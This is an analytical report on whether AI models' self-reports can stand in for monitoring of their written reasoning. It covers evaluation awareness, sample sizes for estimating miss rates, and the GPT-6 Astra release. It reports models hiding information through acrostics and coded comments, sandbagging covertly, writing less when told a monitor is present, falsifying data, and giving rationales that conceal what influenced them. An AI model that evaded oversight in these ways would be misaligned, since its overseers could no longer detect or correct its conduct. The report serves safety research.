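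Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its tool found signs of test recognition in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming tasks), and under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Measured recognition also rose or fell as expected when the researchers altered the model's activations, and it never rose when they rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests. These checks are good evidence that the tool detects something related to test recognition.

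Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test. The results are also sensitive to small errors, because a response counts if any one of 50 descriptions qualifies. If one description in a thousand wrongly qualified, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be counted by mistake as showing recognition (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers found a rate of 4% in real coding sessions and used it as a rough estimate of the background level, so a rate just above 5% in a test is weak evidence of recognition.

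The method can also miss recognition. In the blackmail test, it found less recognition than the model openly stated, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens of a very long response. Its descriptions are also often wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their general themes are accurate about 64% of the time and their specific quotes and numbers about 24%.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a known-answer test for tools of this type. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When they told the model that it wasn't in a test, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. They tried three ways of predicting the symbol from earlier activations. The best version of each had a median AUROC between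 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set none was clearly better than guessing.

Donnelly and colleagues didn't try Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. Donnelly and colleagues' model also responded mainly to exam-like questions and rarely used the symbol when acting as an agent, even when told the task was a test. Their result gives reason to doubt that developers can sort individual safety trials by whether the model recognized the test, but it doesn't refute the finding about Opus 4.6.

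Asking a model whether it was in a test can reveal more than its written reasoning does. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. This supports adding self-reports to written reasoning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the question lets a model look back over the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't reached before, and that the model might also lie.

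### What test recognition does to behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, edited models' reasoning to remove or add statements that the model was being tested. According to The Decoder, removing these statements made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions less common. So a model can behave better in a test than it would elsewhere. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which similar changes had at most small effects on open models. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

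Neither result is about self-reports, but assuming that reports are unaffected would be risky. Suppose a model admits copying 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half the trials as tests, the measured admission rate will be 60%, but in real use, where the model doesn't think it is being tested, the rate will be 30%.

One way to make a model less likely to recognize a test is to make the trials more like real work. Karvonen and colleagues started mostly from real conversations and changed only the detail they wanted to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite the questions in 11 evaluations to sound more natural. The measured rate of test recognition stayed the same or fell in all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Realistic wording may not be enough for long tasks, because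 an invented company with a convenient file of answers could still look suspicious.

Researchers could also alter the model's activations to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, then see whether its reports change. If it confesses less often, that is a warning. But the alteration may also directly affect the parts of the model that control safety behaviour (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026), so a change in the reports might have nothing to do with whether the model thought it was in a test. Comparing the result with random alterations of the same strength would rule out general disruption, but not this direct effect on safety behaviour.

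A developer could also put known-answer cases into its staff's ordinary work, for example by leaving a file of answers in a folder the model uses every day. This seems the closest match to real use, but it is a suggestion, not an established method. The cases would have to be harmless, and rare enough that the model didn't learn to expect them.

Even then, the misbehaviour would be something researchers had thought to plant. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours, including the one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. None helped a model predict which changes to a prompt would alter behaviours that arose naturally. Self-reports could have the same weakness. Researchers can test a cause that a model reports by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but they can't do this when the model reports that nothing was wrong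 and nobody suspects otherwise.

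## What failure rate would be low enough, and how many tests would show it

A developer can use known-answer tests to measure the miss rate and false-alarm rate of a model's self-reports. How low those rates need to be depends on how often the model misbehaves, because reports that work well when misbehaviour is common can be almost useless when it is rare.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a model does a million tasks and conceals misbehaviour in 100 of them. Its self-reports reveal 90% of these cases and raise false alarms on 1% of the innocent tasks. That makes 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of the flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours.

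A second model always reports "nothing to disclose". It is right about 99.99% of tasks, while the first model is right about only 99.0%. The second model's useless reports score higher because nearly all the tasks have nothing to disclose. A developer could truthfully advertise these reports as 99.99% accurate even though they never reveal anything.

The first model's reassuring reports are some evidence of good behaviour, though. When it reports that it has nothing to disclose, the chance of concealed misbehaviour falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. The same report from the second model leaves the chance at 1 in 10,000.

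For half of the first model's flags to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one innocent task in 11,000. Ordinary work can supply most of the innocent tasks needed to test for a rate that low. Misses are harder to measure because researchers have to construct the cases of misbehaviour.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose researchers plant misbehaviour in *n* cases and the model reports it every time. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The researchers can't rule out every value of *p* above zero, but they can find the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

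(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. About 300 trials without a miss therefore support a miss rate under 1%, and about 30,000 support one under 0.01%, each with 95% confidence.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. If the model misses one case, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so researchers need about 475 trials to support the 1% limit.

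Only cases in which the model misbehaved count towards *n*. A developer can't cite a million ordinary tasks with no known misses, because nobody knows how many misses went unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's harms before accepting a finding of no harm.

A model has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. A developer might keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tests ten versions that each miss 1% of cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass, so it should publish the number of attempts along with the result.

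Published failure rates are far above these limits. In Lindsey's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 failed to report about 80% of the injected concepts.

### When 300 trials count as fewer

Researchers might produce 300 trials by writing ten stories and making 30 variations of each. If the model always confesses in some stories and never in others, the researchers have only ten independent trials. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 then gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, instead of 1%.

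Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem for safety-critical software in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They model a series of tests using the failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first. A program that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 uses then has an almost 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

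Salako and Zhao also worked out how confident someone should be if they mostly trust the tests to be independent but aren't certain. Their answer is deliberately pessimistic because it uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with what the person has said. As tests without failures accumulate, this confidence rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero. They suggest that a long record without failures might be misleading because the tests could be too easy, or because the answer key could be wrong and failures could go unrecorded.

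Running more tests without recording a miss can reduce confidence in a model. In an invented example, someone thinks a model is equally likely to miss 0.1% or 10% of cases, and that there is a 5% chance the marking is too lenient to record any miss. The table gives the chance that the model misses 10% of cases.

| Clean trials | Chance that the model misses 10% of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 8% |
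| 300 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 34% |

After 3,000 trials, even the better model should have missed about three cases, so a perfect record would be a reason to suspect the marking. A developer could test the marking by including some reports known to be false and checking that they are marked as false.

The trials also have to resemble the model's real work. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one to the other. Three hundred bookkeeping trials without a failure are therefore weak evidence about a model that writes software, and even weaker if the model can recognise the tests.

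### Carrying a record over to a new model

Developers update their models often, and each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may report differently from the last. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the equivalent problem in ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the new version for a long time.

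They also found that repairs bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the common faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and fixing each one helps less. A developer that retrains a model after every missed confession could well see the same pattern.

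An old record still counts for something if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, calculate how much. If the old system fails at a known rate *p* and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the highest expected failure rate for the new system is

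1 − *c*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the old model misses 1% of cases and the developer is 95% sure that the new one is at least as good. The chance that the new model misses a given case is then at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. Almost all of that comes from the 5% chance that the new model is worse, because a worse model could miss every case. If the developer is 99% sure, the maximum is about 2%.

New tests can lower the figure, and 300 are few enough to repeat for every checkpoint. But the developer can't simply add them to the old total. Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's record as the starting estimate for the new one gives overly optimistic results, even if the assessor is certain the new system is better.

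### How much worse is acceptable

A developer also has to show that a monitor catches nearly as much with self-reports as with written reasoning. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide beforehand on the largest loss of effect they would accept, called the margin. They accept the new drug only if the results rule out a bigger loss. A trial with very few patients would usually find no significant difference even if the new drug were worse, so that finding isn't enough.

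For miss rates *p*₀ with written reasoning and *p*₁ with self-reports, and a margin δ, the number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ δ².

In the formula, 1.645 allows at most a 5% chance of accepting self-reports that are worse by the full margin, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting them if they are just as good. With a 10% miss rate in both arms and a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,800 cases per arm.

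Halving the margin to 1 point raises the number of cases needed per arm to about 11,100, while a 5-point margin needs only about 450. The number also depends on the true miss rates. If self-reports actually miss 11% of cases, they are within the 2-point margin, but the developer would need about 11,600 cases per arm for the same 80% chance of showing it.

Testing both kinds of evidence on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If a monitor reaches a different result with self-reports than with written reasoning in only 6% of cases, about 930 cases judged both ways would be enough. Pairing the cases is straightforward if one model produces both the reasoning and the report. If the developer is also changing the architecture, the two models may misbehave on different tasks, in which case the results can't be paired.

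The margin has to be chosen separately from the formula. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), covers this choice for drugs. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the guidance distinguishes M1, the whole effect of the existing drug, from M2, a smaller margin that is the "largest loss of effect that would be clinically acceptable". A trial that used M1 as its margin would show only that the new drug was more effective than no treatment.

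Suppose a monitor misses 40% of cases when it sees only a model's actions and 10% when it also reads the reasoning. The reasoning then lowers the miss rate by 30 percentage points, which is M1. If a developer allowed the miss rate to rise by 30 points, it could remove the reasoning entirely and still meet its limit. A 15-point margin would keep at least half of the reasoning's benefit, and a 2-point margin would keep at least 93%.

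Drug researchers often can't give seriously ill patients a placebo, so they have to assume that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones. AI developers can test the equivalent assumption by adding an arm in which the monitor sees only the model's actions, because the misbehaviour they plant can be harmless. If the monitor does just as well in that arm as in the others, the cases were too easy to show whether self-reports are any use.

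The developer should also keep comparing new models with the original written reasoning. If it compares each model only with the one before and accepts a 2-point rise in the miss rate each time, five changes could raise the rate from 10% to 20% even though each change passed the test.

### A break-even margin

According to the European Medicines Agency's guideline on choosing margins, one reason to run a non-inferiority trial is that a new drug may be safer than the old one, and doctors need to know how much effectiveness patients would give up for the added safety. A developer can similarly weigh the gains and losses of a switch.

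Let *G* be the gain from switching over a year, *N* the number of tasks, *q* the share of tasks with serious misbehaviour and *L* the average loss from each case that the monitor misses. If the miss rate rises by δ, the extra loss is *N* × *q* × *L* × δ. Setting this equal to the gain gives the break-even margin:

δ = *G* ÷ (*N* × *q* × *L*)

Suppose switching saves $2 million a year. The model does 100 million tasks a year, one in a million involves serious misbehaviour, and each missed case costs $1 million. There are then 100 serious cases a year, and missing all of them would cost $100 million. The margin is $2 million ÷ $100 million, or 2 percentage points.

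The margin depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well, such as the cost of a miss. If each miss costs $10 million, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, and a trial would need about 280,000 cases per arm. If each miss costs $100,000, the margin grows to 20 points. When a single miss could cause a disaster, the average loss means little, so the formula can't justify any particular margin.

False alarms reduce the gain. If self-reports raise the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point and each alarm costs $5 to check, the 100,000 extra alarms use up $500,000 of the $2 million. A self-report may also come after the model has acted, whereas written reasoning can reveal a plan beforehand. A case that the monitor catches too late should count at least partly as a miss.

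The switch might also change how often the model misbehaves. Anwar and colleagues' training made models cheat less as well as write more revealing reasoning, so there is reason to think that changes to a model's reasoning can affect its conduct too. If the rate of misbehaviour goes from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the developer breaks even when

*q*₁*p*₁ = *q*₀*p*₀ + *G* ÷ (*N* × *L*).

With the original figures and no change in behaviour, a developer could accept self-reports that miss up to 12% of cases, compared with the 10% that written reasoning misses. If misbehaviour rose by a fifth, self-reports could miss no more than written reasoning does. If it rose by half, the limit would be 8%. A trial that compares only miss rates can't show such a rise, so the developer also needs to measure how often each model misbehaves.

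### When two monitors miss the same cases

A second monitor can make up for weak self-reports only if it catches cases they miss. Suppose the self-reports and the second monitor each miss 10% of cases. Together they miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same cases. Their individual miss rates don't show how much the misses overlap.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why two systems can fail together even if different teams build them separately. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one system fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. In an invented example, 80% of cases are easy and each of two monitors misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each monitor misses 40% of them. Each monitor therefore misses 10% of all cases. If their mistakes are unrelated within the easy and hard groups, both monitors miss 3.25% of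 all cases, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Experiments have found this pattern in software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call it unrealistic to assume that such systems fail independently.

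Assuming independent failures is probably even less realistic for a model's self-report and its written reasoning, because both come from the same model. If it has learned to leave a goal out of one, it may leave it out of the other too. Using two monitors to read the same report doesn't help if the report omits the goal. A probe of the model's activations might fail on different cases, which would make it better to combine with self-reports, but researchers would have to test this.

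To find out, researchers have to run both safeguards on the same planted cases and count how often both miss. The 3/*n* rule then applies to that count. To show that the safeguards jointly miss under 1% of cases, researchers need about 300 cases without a joint miss, the same number as for a single monitor. They can't show this with fewer cases by running two small tests and multiplying the miss rates.

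### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers have argued since at least the early 1990s about how to show that software almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000.

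Aircraft need a far lower failure rate. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that testing couldn't show that a system was that reliable.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system normally handled one input a month and testing each input took a tenth of a second, the equivalent testing would take 16 days. They set this case aside because aircraft controls don't work that way. Self-reports come closer to it, since a model might make only one report per task and a developer can run many copies at once.

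Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of investigating one behaviour at about $1 to $2, so 30,000 cases might cost $30,000 to $60,000, though long tasks would cost more. Writing that many realistic cases that differ from each other and have reliable answers may be a bigger obstacle than money. If a developer had another model write them, patterns in that model's writing could make the cases more alike than they looked.

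In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the answer key had become more important. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, and rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

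One later response is conservative Bayesian inference, the approach behind Salako and Zhao's work on dependent tests. In a standard Bayesian calculation, an assessor must state before testing how likely every possible failure rate is. In the conservative version, the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, then calculates the worst conclusion consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies this method to the probability that software will keep running without failure.

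Suppose an assessor can justify being 90% sure, before any tests, that a model misses at most 1% of cases. At worst, its expected miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. After 30 clean trials, this worst-case figure falls to about 1.1%, according to a formula in a 2020 paper by Littlewood and colleagues. Most of this large drop comes from the assessor's initial belief. More clean trials can't bring the figure below 1%, because the assessor never ruled out a miss rate of exactly 1%.

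These methods help if there is good independent evidence that a system is reliable. For safety software, that evidence might include a formal analysis of the code. No equivalent exists yet for self-reports, and the published experiments wouldn't justify being 90% sure that a model misses at most 1% of cases.

### What each use requires

Littlewood and Strigini recommend starting from the risk of the whole system and working back to the failure rate its software must meet. The failure rate required of self-reports then depends on what else the developer uses to catch misbehaviour.

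The table uses the invented figures above, with 100 million tasks and 100 serious cases a year.

| How the developer uses self-reports | What it has to show | Smallest test that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| As well as written reasoning | They reveal cases that the monitor would otherwise miss, without too many false alarms | About 1,000 planted cases to find 100 that the monitor misses, and about 33,000 innocent tasks with no false alarms |
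| In place of some written reasoning | The miss rate rises by less than the margin | About 2,800 planted cases per arm for a 2-point margin |
| In place of all written reasoning | The miss rate rises by less than the margin, and few enough cases get through | The same comparison, plus about 300 clean cases for at most one miss a year, or 30,000 for one a century |

Self-reports can be useful alongside written reasoning even if they have a very high miss rate. If a monitor reading the written reasoning misses 10% of cases and self-reports reveal a fifth of those, the combined miss rate falls to 8%. But the developer should test how well people and monitors perform when they read the reasoning and the reports together, because reassuring reports could make them read the reasoning less carefully. If they then missed 13% of cases in the reasoning and the reports still revealed a fifth of those,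 the combined miss rate would be 10.4%, slightly worse than the 10% without reports.

When self-reports replace part of the written reasoning, the planted misbehaviour has to depend on the part that is removed. Suppose the removed steps matter in only 30% of the test cases, and self-reports miss the misbehaviour in 6 percentage points more of those cases than the written reasoning does. Across the whole test, the difference is 1.8 points, which is within a 2-point margin. The developer should therefore apply the margin to the affected cases separately.

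Littlewood and Strigini use the example of a factory replacing its alarm system. They say the risk is fairly easy to assess only if the new alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one, because safety depends partly on the balance between missed and false alarms and on how operators respond. Self-reports differ from written reasoning in content and timing, so matching its miss rate doesn't guarantee the same protection.

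If self-reports are the only account of a model's reasoning, the developer also needs an absolute limit on missed cases. With 100 serious cases a year, a 1% miss rate lets through one a year on average. If the developer has underestimated misbehaviour tenfold, the same rate lets through ten, and keeping the total to one would take a 0.1% miss rate and about 3,000 trials without a miss. These figures assume that no cases can be detected from the model's actions. If a monitor caught 50 of the original 100 cases from actions alone, self-reports could miss 2% of the other 50 and still let through only one a year.

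The nuclear industry avoids relying on a single program for this level of safety. Under British guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers may not assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs a lower failure rate must have a separate safety system. At the Sizewell B power station, according to Salako and Zhao, the target was one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based system and one in 10,000 for a secondary system built from fixed circuits. Multiplying these rates gives one in 10 million, the figure Littlewood and Strigini give for the station's whole protection system, but the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

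A developer could also reduce the damage from each miss, for example by letting the model do only work that people can check and undo. In the break-even example, cutting the loss per miss from $1 million to $100,000 raises the acceptable margin from 2 points to 20. A trial with a 20-point margin needs only about 30 cases per arm, but self-reports that barely passed would lose two thirds of the detection that written reasoning added.

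## What developers have decided so far: GPT-6 Astra and the limits proposed after it

The closest real case to replacing a model's written reasoning with self-reports is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. According to press reports, OpenAI moved some of the model's computation out of the text. In OpenAI's tests, monitors learned less from Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessor's, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI has not announced that it will use self-reports to replace the lost information, and its monitors still read Astra's written reasoning and check its actions.

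### What OpenAI has said about the design

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" in a post on X. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that he didn't deny that OpenAI used recurrent depth. When Hashim asked the company for more detail, it referred him to Pachocki's post.

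Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped layers to keep the model's reasoning legible. Limited use implies some use, so Astra very probably has recurrent depth in some form. OpenAI hasn't said how many layers loop or how often, though Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

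He did say that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but suppose it was 100. Astra could then run up to 200 layers before each token, for example by having 80 layers and running the middle 40 four times (40 + 4 × 40 = 200). A Coconut-style model with 100 layers that took 100 hidden steps would run 10,000 layers. If Pachocki's figure is right and covers all the hidden computation, Astra is much closer to an ordinary deep transformer than to a model that does long hidden reasoning.

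It may not cover everything, though. Geiping and colleagues' looped model could pass its hidden state from one token to the next, and a count of the layers run for each token would leave that chain out. GPT-4 is also an odd comparison, because Astra's predecessor is GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, the increase from Sol to Astra could be more than twofold. Outsiders can't check any of this without knowing the architecture.

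Even a correct figure limits only how many steps a model can take in sequence, not how much it can get done with them.

### Half an hour of maths without writing

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, and its results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute had the model answer competition maths problems without writing reasoning, and estimated its time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes.

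The institute had little time for testing and warns that its figure for Astra may be too high if the model's training data included similar problems. However, a second test, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, had a similar result. It used a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and chains of look-ups, and put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

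Progress had been much slower before Astra. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that this horizon doubled about once a year. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is just over three doublings, so if the two sets of tasks are comparable, OpenAI made about three years of progress at that rate between one model and the next.

Astra can do only so much this way. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested models on questions in which each step depends on the previous answer. Sol did badly on all the examples selected for comparison, while Astra did well on some and badly on others.

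A model can improve ninefold at this task even if its depth has at most doubled. It might recall an intermediate result that an older model had to calculate, or do more of the work in parallel. So keeping a model shallow doesn't guarantee that its reasoning stays in the text. The serial-depth argument still holds for long enough tasks, but they have to be longer than they were for Sol. OpenAI doesn't plan to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off, but the model can still write very little when it doesn't need to write more.

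### What monitors lost

OpenAI ran its monitorability tests on Astra and Sol, varying whether the monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Monitors that saw the reasoning, with or without the actions, did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text. Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, Sol with subtle tricks such as acrostics and Astra usually in conspicuous coded comments.

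Most of the loss came from Astra writing less, and quite often nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra wrote a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. The slight biases in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment also left no trace in the text.

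| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without writing | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed an instruction about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction in the UK institute's version | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, when the model was trying to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
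| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Coding tasks in which the reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

An older model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, followed instructions about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time in texts of the same length. Astra can follow such instructions even when they are absurd. When told not to think about a history question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust in the air, then gave the correct answer.

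Astra also seems to respond to being monitored. OpenAI's researchers told it to attack a decoy service, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking the model to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some attacks at the highest effort settings came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every one.

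That second monitor helps only when the actions look bad, and in a sandbagging test a deliberate mistake looks like a genuine one. OpenAI asked the models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also asked them to avoid detection, a monitor for sandbagging in the reasoning caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also covers actions, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

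Written reasoning was much more useful for monitoring when the task was long. OpenAI chose maths problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and asked it to solve them secretly while it worked on a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything detected this every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion is mostly confined to tasks that don't need written reasoning. The necessity argument therefore still holds for long problems, but Astra can do considerably more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

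### Fewer flags from a weaker monitor

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the model behaves better. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The company sees a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

This can be a sensible trade. If serious misbehaviour really fell from 73 cases to 34, a monitor's miss rate could rise from 10% to about 21% before it missed more cases than it did previously. But both figures include only cases that a monitor flagged, and Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have seriously misbehaved equally often.

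Such a large drop probably reflects a real improvement in conduct for misbehaviour like deleting stored data, which a monitor can see without reading any reasoning. The flags are much weaker evidence about concealed intentions. Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised some tests, since it mentioned a possible test more often than Sol did. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but the models could have recognised tests without mentioning them.

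Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before release, was more cautious. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of the higher effort settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

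*Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they play down how much monitorability the company has lost. The system card documents the loss and the reasons for going ahead, much as example 3(a) in the 2025 position paper recommends. But that example concerns choosing an architecture, and OpenAI didn't describe the architecture or publish a comparison with the same model built without loops.

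### Whether the architecture is to blame

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, along with the ability to work without writing. OpenAI was still investigating the cause. Its statement about architecture doesn't cover short or missing reasoning, which accounted for most of the lost monitorability.

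OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines four influences on monitorability: the model's initial training on text, its architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data generated by other models. Better initial training and "some architectural changes" made models better able to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could give models more control over what they wrote.

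This fits OpenAI's September statement about control, but it doesn't rule out recurrent depth as a cause. If some architectural changes help a model work without writing, and Astra's reasoning became less useful largely because it wrote less, recurrent depth could well have contributed. The summary doesn't divide Astra's improvement between architecture and better initial training, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much recurrent depth contributed.

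OpenAI calls the two measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and one that can disguise its reasoning may not do so. Inc. Russia's summary of the study adds that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors. Astra's sandbagging results suggest the opposite, so the relationship probably depends on the task. Even so, the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

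That forecast isn't certain to come true, because developers can choose how to spend their computing power. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model reasoning at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. A developer that says it has to rely on self-reports should therefore explain why it won't pay for longer reasoning.

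Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it catch violations. In a UK AI Security Institute simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result. The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, and the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

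### How much more to give up

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 position paper, have joined Jasmine Wang in a public call to preserve monitoring of written reasoning. All three worked at OpenAI until it dismissed them. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reports their argument that dangerous behaviour becomes harder to notice as models' reasoning becomes less visible, so researchers need to keep developing this kind of oversight for more advanced models. Taken strictly, their position would allow no further loss of visibility while safety still depends on reading the written reasoning.

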